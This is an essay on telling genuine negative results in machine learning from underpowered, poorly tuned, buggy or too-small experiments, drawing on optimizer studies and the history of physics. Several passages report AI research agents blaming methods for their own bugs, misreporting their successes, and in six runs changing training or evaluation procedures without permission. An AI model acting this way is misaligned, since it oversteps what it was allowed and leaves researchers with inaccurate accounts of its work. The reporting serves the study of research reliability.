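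The sampling scale matters as well as the width of the range. Suppose a team draws learning rates between 0.00001 and 1. Only about 1 per cent of the trials fall below 0.01 if the team draws the rates evenly, compared with 60 per cent if it draws their logarithms evenly. A method that needs a small learning rate would look ineffective in the first search and easy to tune in the second, although the stated range is the same.

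The bound also covers only the space that was searched. A million random trials with ε fixed at its default would provide no information about Adam with a large ε. Choi and colleagues found that, within their final search spaces, fewer than 20 trials would often have given similar results. But they acknowledge that their first guesses at those spaces drew on earlier experience with the models and optimizers, and that this effort is hard to measure. The limit is serious for new methods, because the people testing them have no such experience. Fifty-nine failures are good evidence against a method if the space is one that an expert on it would have chosen, but much weaker evidence if the space was a guess.

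### Why the winner needs fresh seeds

A long search can also make an ineffective method appear to work. Suppose the image team tries 59 configurations, one run each, and all of them have a true mean score of 81.0 per cent, the same as the baseline. With a standard deviation of 0.35 points between seeds, the best of the 59 runs will on average score about 81.8. If the team reported that score, it would be claiming a useful gain of about 0.8 points, although the method has no effect.

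The remedy is to use the search only to choose the few best configurations, then run those again with new seeds and estimate their performance from the new runs alone. The power calculations for seeds determine how many new runs are needed. The baseline should go through the same procedure. Otherwise, one method's average score will be compared with the other's highest score, which is partly luck.

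Choosing among configurations can also make a working method appear to fail. Researchers normally choose a configuration by its score on validation data, then report its score on separate test data. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied searches in which the validation score keeps improving while the test score gets worse. They define overtuning as the test error of the configuration with the best validation score so far, minus the lowest test error of any configuration that has held that lead. They reanalyzed seven large collections of published searches, excluding searches in which tuning barely improved the test score. About 60 per cent of the remaining searches had no overtuning. In about 10 per cent, it was so severe that the final choice did worse on the test data than the first configuration tried. Some collections had almost none,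 while in others more than 15 per cent of the searches were this severe.

If a team tunes a method for a long time on a small validation set and then gets a poor test score, the tuning itself could be the cause. Comparing the tuned configuration with the default on fresh data would reveal the worst cases.

Evidence from larger experiments is more reassuring. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately chose hyperparameters by their test scores, which textbooks forbid. They trained 36,000 models, in searches of 30 random configurations each. In 20 of the 24 combinations of network and dataset in their main results, this inflated the score by less than one standard deviation of the variation between runs. On the image tasks the inflation was about half a standard deviation. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, provided all of them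 were tuned the same way.

A bias of half a standard deviation is harmless when one method is clearly better than the other. It matters more for a claim of no difference, because the margin for such a claim can easily be that small. If only one of the two methods has benefited from selection, the bias could be as large as the margin itself.

### Reporting results by tuning budget

A single best score doesn't show how much tuning was needed to reach it. Dodge and colleagues proposed in 2019 that researchers report the expected best score as a function of the number of configurations tried. If F(x) is the fraction of random trials that scored x or less, the best of k trials scores x or less with probability F(x)ᵏ, and the mean of that distribution is the expected best score after k trials. A researcher who has run 50 trials can use them to estimate the expected best score for any smaller number,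 without additional training.

In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) made a similar calculation for two current optimizers, AdamW and Muon. AdamW is a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Muon treats each layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts the update so that no single direction dominates it. The researchers tried 23 configurations of each optimizer on each of four tasks, then reran the best ones with five new seeds. After this full search, Muon had a lower test loss (a measure of prediction error) in all 20 paired comparisons.

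They then asked how far behind the best of the 23 a researcher who tried only a few randomly chosen configurations would be, on average. Their metric was the average validation loss over the course of training.

| Configurations tried | Average shortfall, AdamW | Average shortfall, Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

On the two language models, Muon's advantage over AdamW after the full search was only 3 to 4 per cent on this measure. Applying the average shortfalls to those models gives a rough estimate of what a smaller search would have found. Muon would lead by 2 to 3 per cent with five random configurations per optimizer but trail by 1 to 2 per cent with one, so a team that tried only one would have reported a negative result.

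Akhtar and colleagues point out that these figures hold only for the 23 configurations in each pool. Equal numbers of configurations do not guarantee that both pools cover their search spaces equally well. The result also depends on which resource is held equal. Muon's steps took longer in the software they used, and when they gave both optimizers the same training time, AdamW was ahead on both language models.

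### Tuning in recent optimizer comparisons

Since 2023, researchers have proposed many replacements for AdamW, often claiming that the new optimizers train language models twice as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten of them and found that none was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. They measured speed by the amount of training text needed to reach a given loss. Many of the larger claims came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe for a model with 100 million weights, changing AdamW's learning rate alone made training up to twice as fast.

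Their tuning shows what a careful comparison involves. AdamW has at least eight hyperparameters worth tuning, and testing every combination of five values for each would take at least 390,625 runs. So they varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. One pass with five values each takes about 40 runs. They did this for every optimizer in six combinations of model size and amount of training text, then tuned only the most sensitive hyperparameters in six more.

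This kind of search is efficient, but it gives no guarantee like the one from 59 random failures. It stops where no single change helps, even if two changes together would. For example, Adam behaves like momentum when ε and the learning rate α are both made very large. Raising only ε a billionfold makes the steps far too small, and raising only α a billionfold makes them far too large, so a search that changes one at a time misses this region. Choi and colleagues avoided this problem by searching over ε and the ratio α/ε.

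A null result at one batch size, the number of examples used for each training step, may not hold at another. Shallue and colleagues (2019) found that the gap in training time between SGD and momentum can grow with batch size. Choi and colleagues cite this finding and name their use of a fixed batch size for each task as a major limitation. Wen and colleagues found that the optimizer Muon beat another, Mars, but a study by Semenov and others, published at about the same time, ranked Muon below Mars. Wen and colleagues suggest that batch size largely explains the difference. They used batches of at least 400,000 tokens (pieces of text), while the most thoroughly tuned experiments in the Semenov study used at most 100,000.

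Checking every batch size properly takes a lot of compute because the best learning rate can change with batch size, and each one needs its own search. To estimate their error bars, Choi and colleagues ran 250 or 500 trials per search on their four main tasks. With six optimizers, that comes to about 9,000 trained networks, not counting the preliminary searches. Doing the same at five batch sizes would take about 45,000.

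### Can small models lower the bill?

The obvious way to save compute is to tune on a small model and reuse the settings on the large one. Language model developers commonly increase the training text in proportion to the model's size, so the compute for a run grows with the square of the size. A run with 1.2 billion weights then takes about 85 times as much compute as one with 130 million. A search of 59 configurations on the small model would take less compute than a single run of the large one, and a search of 299 would take about as much as three and a half large runs.

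Tuning on small models works only if the best settings stay the same or change predictably as models grow. Wen and colleagues used their tuned small models to fit a formula for each sensitive hyperparameter, then applied it to models with 1.2 billion weights. They checked the formula with a full search at that size for AdamW, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. For Muon they relied on the formula. Muon was about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW in the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion weights. Extrapolating the trend to 7 billion weights, they predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW.

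That forecast is a negative result about Muon at a size where they had not trained it, and others have challenged the tuning behind it. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived rules for how the learning rate and weight decay of Muon and two related optimizers should change with model size. With these rules, all three stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. The advantage quickly vanished when the scaling was incorrect. Qiu and colleagues suspect that poorly chosen settings for larger models are the main reason studies disagree about Muon, but they call this a hypothesis because the experiments also differ in other ways.

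Small errors in settings such as the learning rate can completely hide a real speedup because loss falls slowly as computing power grows. A 2 per cent change in loss corresponds to a 40 per cent change in the computing power needed to reach it, by the estimate that Qiu and colleagues use. In one experiment by Wen and colleagues, doubling the best learning rate shrank one optimizer's advantage over another.

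The best learning rate can easily move by that much. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, trained networks of very different depths and widths and found that the best learning rate for AdamW and Muon varied by a factor of two to four. Changing the optimizers to keep the size of each weight matrix and each update fixed reduced this factor to about 1.4. With this change, Muon trained 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as AdamW at 1.2 billion weights, compared with about 1.1 times for ordinary Muon.

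This shows that the shrinking advantage is not a fixed property of this family of optimizers. But the method changed as well as its settings, so the result doesn't prove that better tuning alone would have preserved ordinary Muon's advantage.

Transferring settings from a smaller model therefore greatly reduces the compute needed for tuning, but it adds an assumption that the checker has to test. The baseline again has an advantage, because a new method usually has no rules for how its settings should change with size. A modest test is to run the large model at the transferred learning rate, at half that rate and at double it. If the transferred rate is clearly not the best of the three, the transfer has failed, and a poor score at that size is not yet evidence against the method.

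## How can a checker tell a failed idea from a faulty implementation?

A thorough search over settings gives no evidence about a method if the code never applies it. Suppose the image team adds a penalty to its training objective to stop the network from relying on an image's background. A programmer can compute the penalty correctly and print it in the log, but misplace one command so that the software treats the penalty as a constant when it calculates how to change the weights. The network then trains just as the baseline does and scores about 81 per cent, whatever the seed and however large the penalty. The team would see much the same scores if the code were correct but the idea were worthless.

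Many coding errors weaken a method or switch it off in this way, so the symptom of the error is the very result that the team reports. Let p be the probability, before the experiment, that the method works, and b the probability that the code contains an error that disables it. If a working method always succeeds when the code is right, then

P(method works | failure) = pb / (1 − p + pb).

Suppose the probability p that a method works is one half, and the probability b that its implementation contains a disabling error is one fifth. If the experiment fails, the method still has a one in six chance of working. The probability of a disabling error rises from one in five to one in three, whereas a success would have ruled one out. The numbers are invented, but a failure always makes such an error more likely.

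Some faults do not look like mistakes. In one case study in *The Agentic Researcher*, an AI agent worked with an existing code base whose version of the Muon optimizer lacked weight decay, yet training ran normally. The agent changed one thing at a time and found that adding weight decay improved the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 2 per cent.

### Why an expected failure gets less debugging

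Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the gyromagnetic ratio of the electron, which relates its magnetism to its rotation. According to the historian Peter Galison, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, they stopped looking for systematic errors once they got the value of 1 that their model predicted. Other physicists repeated the measurement many times because it was important, and they settled on a value that contradicted the model. Researchers rarely retest a training method that many times when it fails as everyone expected.

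AI agents have a similar habit. *The Agentic Researcher* reports that after a crash, agents often claim that the approach "doesn't work" and move on, although most of these crashes come from simple bugs. In its example, the agent ran out of memory and wrongly blamed the method. This anecdote has no figures, so it shows that the mistake happens but not how often.

The guide lists steps the agent has to take before blaming the method: clear the memory between experiments, store fewer intermediate values, process the network's layers one at a time, and print a memory report to find the step that causes the spike. The agent may report a scaling limit only if all of this fails. Unlike a crash, though, the misplaced command in the image team's code would not alert anyone to a problem.

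### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that when a failure is in doubt, having someone competent repeat the experiment can lead to circular reasoning. His main case was Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, who claimed in 1969 to have detected gravitational waves, the faint disturbances that general relativity predicts when large masses accelerate. Weber's detector was a large aluminum bar that the waves were supposed to make vibrate. He reported about seven events a day, around a thousand times the rate physicists expected from the theory. Six other groups looked for the waves and found nothing.

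The six groups' results could mean that Weber was wrong or that their own detectors were poor. A good detector is one that gives the correct result, but the correct result depends on whether detectable gravitational waves are reaching the Earth, and nobody can find that out without a good detector. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. In his view, a single dispute settles both who did the experiment competently and what it should have found.

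The physicists Collins interviewed also judged one another by reputation, laboratory size and even nationality, and he inferred that no scientific criterion could settle the matter. In *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a commentary on Collins's chapter, Feiten points out that this inference is weak, since people may use bad criteria even when good ones exist.

The regress disappears where success is unmistakable. Collins also studied physicists trying to build a type of laser that was very hard to get working. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* includes a passage from Collins explaining that a working laser of this type can vaporize concrete. Nobody therefore doubted that the laser ought to work or wondered whether a particular one did, and a builder who failed knew that the apparatus was at fault. Someone reimplementing a well-established training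 method can likewise blame a failure on the implementation, but someone testing a new method is closer to the position of Weber's critics.

### Calibration on known effects

Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, replied that experimenters can test an apparatus on something other than the disputed effect. Before trusting a new spectrometer on an unknown substance, they check that it reproduces the known spectral lines of hydrogen. Franklin (2010) recounts in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* that Weber's critics did much the same, feeding pulses of known energy into their detectors and finding them in the output. Neither Weber nor his critics could find such pulses using Weber's analysis procedure. The critics also ran his procedure on their own data and found no waves, and they exchanged data and programs with one another.

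None of this required prior agreement about gravitational waves. Boyd makes the general point in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* that calibration need not be circular, because it uses a different signal from the one the experiment is designed to detect. Calibration still depends on earlier measurements, which depend on others, and physicists end this chain at assumptions they are prepared to revise.

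Collins replies that calibration assumes that the substitute signal closely resembles the real one. He thinks Weber could have defended his claim for longer by rejecting the test pulses. One researcher objected that a jolt to one end of a bar is not equivalent to a wave acting on the whole of it. Weber suggested that the real pulses were longer than his critics assumed, though another physicist, Ronald Drever, had searched for longer pulses and found none. Franklin accepts that questions about the substitute signal deserve an answer, but he considers this case unusual and says that in most experiments the substitute is clearly adequate. In a joint chapter from 2016, Franklin and Collins say that they still disagree about historical method and the intentions of the people involved, but no longer about deep principle.

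In software, a positive control, which is a test on a known effect, checks only the code it runs. Franklin is therefore right about all the code that the known effect and the new method share, but Collins's objection still applies to the rest.

The Weber affair also shows that a bug can produce a positive result. In *Detection of gravity waves challenged*, a 1974 exchange of letters in Physics Today, the physicist Richard Garwin described an error in the Maryland group's program that had created nearly all the apparent coincidences between two detectors on a four-day tape. Weber replied that two other laboratories had made larger errors on the same tape, and that it took all the groups 14 months to reach reasonable agreement about it.

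### Four steps before believing a null result

To apply Franklin's reply, the image team can first reproduce a published number, then plant an effect of known size and recover it, then confirm that the method changes what it is meant to change, and only then interpret the null result. Physicists do much of this work while commissioning an instrument, before the main experiment. Doing it early also helps because the team cannot yet know whether it will like the result.

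To reproduce a published number, the team runs the baseline with the settings from its paper and compares the scores. A mismatch points to the data, the training loop, the scoring or something the paper left out. A match is evidence that the code shared by the two methods works, but it doesn't test the penalty code. The comparison can also miss small errors, because with a standard deviation of 0.35 points between seeds, three runs determine the average only to within about 0.4 points. An error that lowers the score by a quarter of a point would easily go unnoticed. If the team runs the baseline paper's original program, it will also reproduce any mistakes in that program.

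Planting an effect can take very little work. The team could take the baseline's answers to 10,000 test images, correct 50 of the wrong ones by hand, and check that the reported accuracy rises by exactly half a point. That tests only the scoring. To test the training as well, the team can add a technique known to improve accuracy by about half a point to one group of runs and see whether the comparison detects the difference. This takes about nine runs per group. To test the penalty itself, the team can build an artificial dataset on which a correctly implemented penalty has to help. If every cow in the training images stands on grass and every cow in the test images stands on sand, a network that relies on backgrounds should do badly, and training with the penalty should greatly improve its accuracy.

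A checker has to add the planted effect before any step that might remove it. The designers of one particle physics experiment originally set it to record only events that produced a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. It later became an important search for weak neutral currents, which produce no muon, so the original design would have missed every one. If a checker had added an artificial event after that filter, it would have shown up in the results, and the checker would have wrongly concluded that the experiment could detect neutral currents.

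The size of the artificial signal also matters. In 1881 Albert Michelson looked for the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, by watching for a shift in a pattern of light and dark fringes. He saw none and declared the hypothesis of a stationary ether wrong. *Doing Much About Nothing* (Franklin, 2004) explains that Michelson had miscalculated and should have expected a shift only half as large, about 0.04 of a fringe. He and Edward Morley later admitted that this was hardly more than the experimental error. In 1887 they made the light path ten times longer, expected a shift of 0.4 of a fringe, and found less than a twentieth of that. Testing the first apparatus with an artificial shift of the size Michelson originally calculated would have shown only that it could detect a shift twice as large as the hypothesis predicted.

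Even if the code recovers a planted effect, the real effect may be of a different kind. For example, the penalty may work on artificial cows while the code mishandles ordinary photographs.

The third step is to check whether the method changes what it is supposed to change. The team trains some networks with no penalty and some with a heavy one, then swaps the backgrounds and measures how often each group's answers change. If the two groups don't differ, the code is probably not applying the penalty. This check would expose the misplaced command immediately. If the penalized networks rely less on backgrounds but are no more accurate, the result is evidence against the idea itself.

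*The Agentic Researcher* adds two checks. The first is a short script that compares a formula in the code with a brute-force calculation on tiny examples, which would catch a missing factor of two. That error is harmless in a penalty with an adjustable weight, because tuning the weight makes up for it, but a wrong sign matters if the team tries only positive weights. The second check is to calculate the largest possible gain in advance. If backgrounds cause only 30 of the errors on 10,000 images, even a perfect penalty would raise accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, and three runs per method would probably miss it.

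This step cannot show that the team measured the right quantity, or that the method changed it by enough to affect accuracy.

Suppose these checks together would expose four out of five disabling errors, and the code passes. In the earlier example, the probability that the method works despite its failure then falls from one in six to one in 22. The null result still depends on the number of runs, the settings, and whether the experiment was large enough.

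A checker can sometimes prove that the idea itself is at fault. In another case study from *The Agentic Researcher*, a method for removing weights from language models gave inconsistent results and occasionally failed catastrophically. The agent had the mathematical derivation as well as the code, and it established that the method was mathematically flawed and could not be fixed.

### How often the process is at fault

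*RECLAIM* gives some idea of how often a failed reproduction is the fault of whoever attempted it. It tested four AI agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference, with each agent attempting each paper once. For each paper, the researchers fixed in advance one number to reproduce, a tolerance, and a budget of up to 96 hours on an H100, a powerful AI processor. The agents had the code, data and trained weights for 34 papers. For another 33 they had to train the model, and for the last 33 they had to write the code as well. A separate language model graded the runs from their logs and outputs instead of relying on the agents' reports, and its verdicts mostly agreed with those of human graders.

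The agents reproduced the number in 73 of 400 attempts. The best agent succeeded on 41 per cent of the papers with everything available, but no agent succeeded on more than 15 per cent of those where it had to write the code. A language model assigned a main cause to 299 of the failures.

| Main cause | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| Faithful attempt, but the number was outside the tolerance | 76 |
| Rebuilt the method without checking the result | 63 |
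| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong model or file | 37 |
| Failed before producing any number | 31 |
| Could not install or build the software | 24 |
| Never started an experiment | 13 |
| Repeated a number that came with the code | 9 |

Every row except the top one lists a fault in the process, and these faults account for 223 of the 299 failures (about 75 per cent). The unsuccessful runs rarely failed for lack of computing power, since they used on average only 29 per cent of their budget.

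Agents ran the original authors' main program in 58 of 73 successes and 160 of 299 failures. Part of this gap arises because some papers had no program to run. If we exclude those papers, and assume that no agent ran an authors' program for them, the figures become 58 of 60 successes and between 77 and 89 per cent of failures, so a smaller gap remains.

When successful agents had to rebuild part of a method, they checked that part against a number in the paper before using much computing power on it. One agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did this kind of check on one paper and skipped it on another. On the first paper, the authors' scoring program ran out of memory, so the agent rewrote it and compared its version with the original. On the second, it replaced a missing software package with an untested substitute, which the grader disqualified. Small trial runs, which can show that a program finishes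 but not that it computes the right thing, made less difference. They appeared in 62 per cent of successes and 49 per cent of failures.

The 75 per cent figure describes agents working from other people's papers, and for reasons of cost they did not include any of the Claude, GPT or Gemini models. It is not the chance that a human team's negative result comes from a bug. Still, counting all 299 failures as evidence against the papers would have been wrong in most cases. The agents' own verdicts were also unreliable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 successes and the grader confirmed 27, so in at least eight runs it had reproduced the number without claiming to.

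The 76 faithful attempts are the hardest to interpret. The agent may have made a subtle mistake, the seed or the hardware may have shifted the score, or the published number may be wrong. People could narrow down the cause by reproducing the same papers on the same machines, but the *RECLAIM* researchers decided against it, partly because of the effort.

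## Would the method have worked at a larger scale?

If the method still shows no gain after the image team has run enough seeds, searched the settings properly and confirmed that its code applies the penalty, a defender can say that the network was too small, the images too few or the training too short. This explanation costs more to rule out than any of the others.

When the training text grows in proportion to a language model's size, compute grows with the square of that size, so a model four times larger takes about sixteen times the compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run with a billion weights takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

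Every other check also takes more compute on a larger model. Given the variation between seeds, the image team needed about ten runs per method to rule out a difference of half a point. If compute grows with the square of model size for its networks too, those 20 runs would take as much compute as 320 of the original runs at four times the size, and as much as 5,120 at sixteen times. The team also couldn't test every size, since a defender of the method can always propose a larger one.

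### How data, model size and training length change the winner

The Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, compared it with ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks. Convolutional networks are designed on the assumption that neighboring pixels belong together and that a pattern can appear anywhere in the image, whereas ViT has to learn most of this from examples. The ResNets performed better when both kinds of network were trained on the 1.3 million images in ImageNet, but ViT performed better when they were trained on 303 million images.

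To isolate the effect of data, they also trained ViTs and ResNets on random subsets of the larger collection, using the same settings. One ViT did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed on 9 million images, but better on 90 million or more. A laboratory that stopped at 9 million would have had a large and genuine negative result. Few outsiders could have trained on more, because the full collection of 303 million images belongs to Google and is not public. The baseline ResNet in the main comparison took 9,900 core-days on Google's own chips, while one ViT that matched or beat it took 680.

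ViT's need for data depends partly on its training settings. Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) found in *How to train your ViT?* that more compute, with stronger regularization and more alteration of the training images, could make up for having about a tenth as much data.

Model size can also change the result of a comparison. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested hybrids, which process the image with a convolutional network before passing it to a transformer. Hybrids were slightly better than pure transformers at small computing budgets, but the difference vanished in larger models. Muon's lead over AdamW also shrinks as models grow, and a later section describes an alignment method that showed no gain on a production model. Enlarging the model without adding data can also mislead. The large ViT did worse than the medium one when both learned from ImageNet, about the same with 14 million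 images, and better only with 303 million. A checker who quadrupled the model's size but kept the small dataset would have wrongly concluded that scale makes ViT worse.

A common reference point for training length is the Chinchilla optimum, about 20 tokens of text per weight. Wen and colleagues found that Muon was the best optimizer near that amount, but two others, Kron and Soap, overtook it at eight times as much. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), the study that ranked Muon below Mars, Semenov and others found that Soap beat AdamW up to the Chinchilla optimum but lost to it in longer training. Wen and colleagues found Soap still slightly ahead of AdamW at eight times the optimum, so the point at which AdamW overtakes Soap must also depend on other choices.

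Stopping both runs early to save compute can give the wrong ranking, because the optimizer with the lower loss halfway through a long run may not have the lower loss at the end. Training usually ends with a gradual reduction of the learning rate, and Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimizers cross several times during this phase.

### Thirty reproductions on small budgets

In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents reproduce 30 well-known methods from 12 areas of machine learning with reduced resources. For each method, a contract listed the paper's claims, datasets, baselines, expected scores and computing budget. Their published example contract, for a text retrieval method called DPR, allows 18 hours on a laptop graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. After each run, the system checked the scores, used a language model to review the reasoning,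 and searched the code for the components the method requires.

Nearly all of these methods have long records of success, so the exercise works as a positive control for small experiments. If one of them appears to fail in a run, the most likely explanation is that the run was inadequate. Yu and colleagues classified four runs as having reversed the original conclusion because of scale.

| Method | What the run left out | Outcome |
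|---|---|---|
| ViT | Pretraining on a large dataset | Accuracy fell by 20 points and convolutional networks won |
| PEGASUS, which summarizes text | The pretrained weights; the agent trained from scratch on 50,000 examples, three times over | It scored 32 per cent below BERT and 55 per cent below BART, two other language models |
| U-Net, which outlines structures in medical images | Most of the data, including a main benchmark | A shallower version beat the full network |
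| SimCLR, which learns from unlabeled images | All the baseline runs | The agent concluded only that it did better than chance |

These four cases vary in quality. SimCLR shows no reversal, because the agent never ran anything to compare it with. PEGASUS is mainly a pretraining method, so a run without the pretrained weights tested something else. The agent skipped the weights after a download error, which has little to do with scale.

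The ViT result agrees with the original paper, where ViT also lost to convolutional networks without a large dataset. The agent probably measured correctly, but its result doesn't justify a conclusion about ViT in general. U-Net is the clearest example of a reversal caused by scale alone.

The study shows that a small budget can reverse a conclusion, but not how often this happens. Yu and colleagues counted four cases in 30, though a strict reader might accept only one or two. Their classification relied partly on software that searched the agents' reports for phrases such as "baseline outperform". They also did not rerun the four methods with full resources, so the evidence that the methods would work at a larger scale comes from the original papers.

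Small budgets were often enough. Thirteen runs, including those for DPR and ResNet, passed every check and reached the published conclusions. The most common fault, found in 16 runs, was stopping before all the planned comparisons had finished. In six, the agent changed the training or evaluation procedure without permission.

A checker should therefore ask for a list of everything the experimenters reduced. Some reductions are harmless. Yu and colleagues' system lets an agent that runs out of memory process fewer images at a time and add up the results, which leaves the experiment essentially unchanged. But it forbids shrinking the images from 256 to 64 pixels across, which an agent without such rules might do to make the program finish.

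### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Engineers have long pruned trained networks, removing weights that contribute little, so that the networks take less computation to run. In 2019 Frankle and Carbin reported that the small network left after pruning could have learned the task by itself. They trained a network, removed the smallest weights, reset the others to their values before training, and trained again, repeating this until few weights remained. In small image networks, the remaining subnetwork matched the accuracy of the full one. They called it a winning ticket and proposed that ordinary networks contain such subnetworks, which is known as the lottery ticket hypothesis.

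The procedure then failed in deeper networks, as Liu and others, Gale and others, and Frankle and Carbin all reported. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) gives figures for one such network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. The full network scored 90.5 per cent. The procedure's subnetwork, with a sixth of the weights, scored 87.7 per cent, the same as a subnetwork made by removing weights at random. A reader could reasonably have concluded that winning tickets exist only in small networks.

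But one result already suggested that the settings mattered. Frankle and Carbin could find winning tickets in two deep networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, if they raised the learning rate gradually at the start of training. They had no principled reason for this change, and it often altered how the full network behaved.

Frankle and colleagues found a simpler remedy. They rewound the remaining weights to their values from slightly after the start of training, rather than resetting them to their values before it. For ResNet-18 they went back to step 500 of 30,000, and for VGG-19 to step 100 of 112,000. The subnetworks then did better than the full networks at the original learning rates. On ImageNet, where resetting to step zero had failed, they removed 70 per cent of the weights of the larger ResNet-50 without losing accuracy by rewinding to a point 4.4 per cent of the way through training.

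The original procedure returned the weights to their values at step zero, and nobody had treated the choice of step as a hyperparameter. Step zero worked in small networks but failed in large ones, and the method's apparent limit of scale was partly due to this choice. Finding this out took a lot of work, since Frankle and colleagues trained more than 6,500 networks for their experiments on small images and more than 600 for ImageNet.

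The remedy also changed the claim. *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (2021) points out that rewinding requires training the full network first, whereas the original hypothesis raised the possibility of training only the small one from the start. The reported failures were accurate for resetting to step zero with the standard learning rates, but they did not refute even the original hypothesis. It says that a good subnetwork exists, and the experiments showed only that one procedure failed to find it. Other researchers still found the revised version useful. *Playing the lottery with rewards and multiple languages* (2019) used rewinding by default in its experiments on reinforcement learning and language.

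### Measuring the trend across sizes

A checker who cannot afford a full-scale run can measure the difference between the methods at several smaller sizes and see whether it grows or shrinks as the size increases.

This requires tuning at every size, and small models can be the hardest to tune. Lourie and colleagues trained language models with randomly chosen settings and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the lowest achievable loss. The share was 7.9 per cent for models with 4 million weights and 28.1 per cent for models with 134 million. To have a 95 per cent chance of including one that good, a checker would need 37 random configurations at the smaller size and 10 at the larger. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 or 16 configurations per size, they could not see a reliable trend. The trend became clear with 64 and accurate with 256. If small models show no trend,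 poor tuning may therefore be the reason. Fortunately, their smallest models train in under an hour on a single processor.

Suppose the image team tests its method at the original size, twice that size and four times that size, with ten runs per method at each. Let Δ be the new method's advantage in percentage points after x doublings, and assume that it follows a straight line, Δ = a + bx. With a standard deviation of 0.35 points between seeds, each measured difference has a standard error of 0.16, and the standard error of the line at x is

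0.16 × √(1/3 + (x − 1)²/2).

If all three differences are exactly zero, the line is flat, but it becomes less certain the further the team extends it. The table gives the largest gain consistent with the data, using a one-sided 95 per cent limit.

| Size compared with the original | Largest gain not ruled out (points) | Cost of testing that size directly, in original runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.24 | 320 |
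| 8 times | 0.39 | 1,280 |
| 16 times | 0.57 | 5,120 |
| 64 times | 0.92 | 81,920 |

The three measurements together took as much compute as 420 original runs. If half a point is the smallest useful gain and the trend stays straight, the team can rule out a useful gain at up to eight times the original size, but not at sixteen times.

The slope can also be a reason to doubt a negative result. If the differences were −0.4, −0.2 and 0, the new method would not have beaten the baseline at any size tested. But extending the line gives a difference of +0.4 at sixteen times the original size and +0.6 at thirty-two times, so the team should not abandon the method yet.

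A straight line is only a convenient approximation. The loss of a language model usually follows a curve closer to

L(N) = E + A/N^α,

where N is the number of weights and E is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain however large the model became. Two methods can have different values of E, A and α. In very large models the A terms shrink towards zero, so the comparison depends on the two values of E, which small models hardly constrain. Lourie and colleagues fitted such curves to separate samples of 128 runs, using models of 4 to 34 million weights. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of E varied wildly.

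Lourie and colleagues also compared two language model designs that differ in whether normalization, a step that rescales the signals inside the network, comes before each block of computation (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). They trained models with 4, 34 and 134 million weights, using about as much compute in total as five runs with a billion weights. Pre-norm improved faster over that range. When they let each design have its own E, the fitted curves predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm at sizes larger than those tested. When they assumed a common E, the curves predicted that pre-norm would stay ahead. The same runs support both forecasts, so a claim based on them should not extend far beyond the sizes measured.

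In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well small models predict which training dataset will give the best results at a larger size. They trained models on 25 text datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to a billion weights. In about 80 per cent of pairs, the dataset that gave the better model at 150 million weights also did so at a billion. Eight ways of fitting a trend across sizes predicted no better for the same compute. Some of the wrong predictions probably involved datasets that were nearly tied, since scores at the largest size could vary by 2 points between random seeds. The study compared only datasets, so the 80 per cent figure may not apply to training methods.

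A single size may therefore be as good as a fitted trend for picking a winner, but a negative result needs a limit on the gain at larger sizes, which a single size cannot provide. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) uses a fitted trend to calculate the probability that a variant will beat the baseline at full scale. It suggests calculating the probability of a meaningful improvement, such as 1 per cent, rather than of any improvement, which is the same reasoning as for an equivalence margin.

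### When the trend is not smooth

The main objection to extrapolating from small models is that abilities can appear suddenly at larger scales. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, and adds that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from small models. If a method's benefit can emerge this way, no number of small experiments can rule it out at a larger scale.

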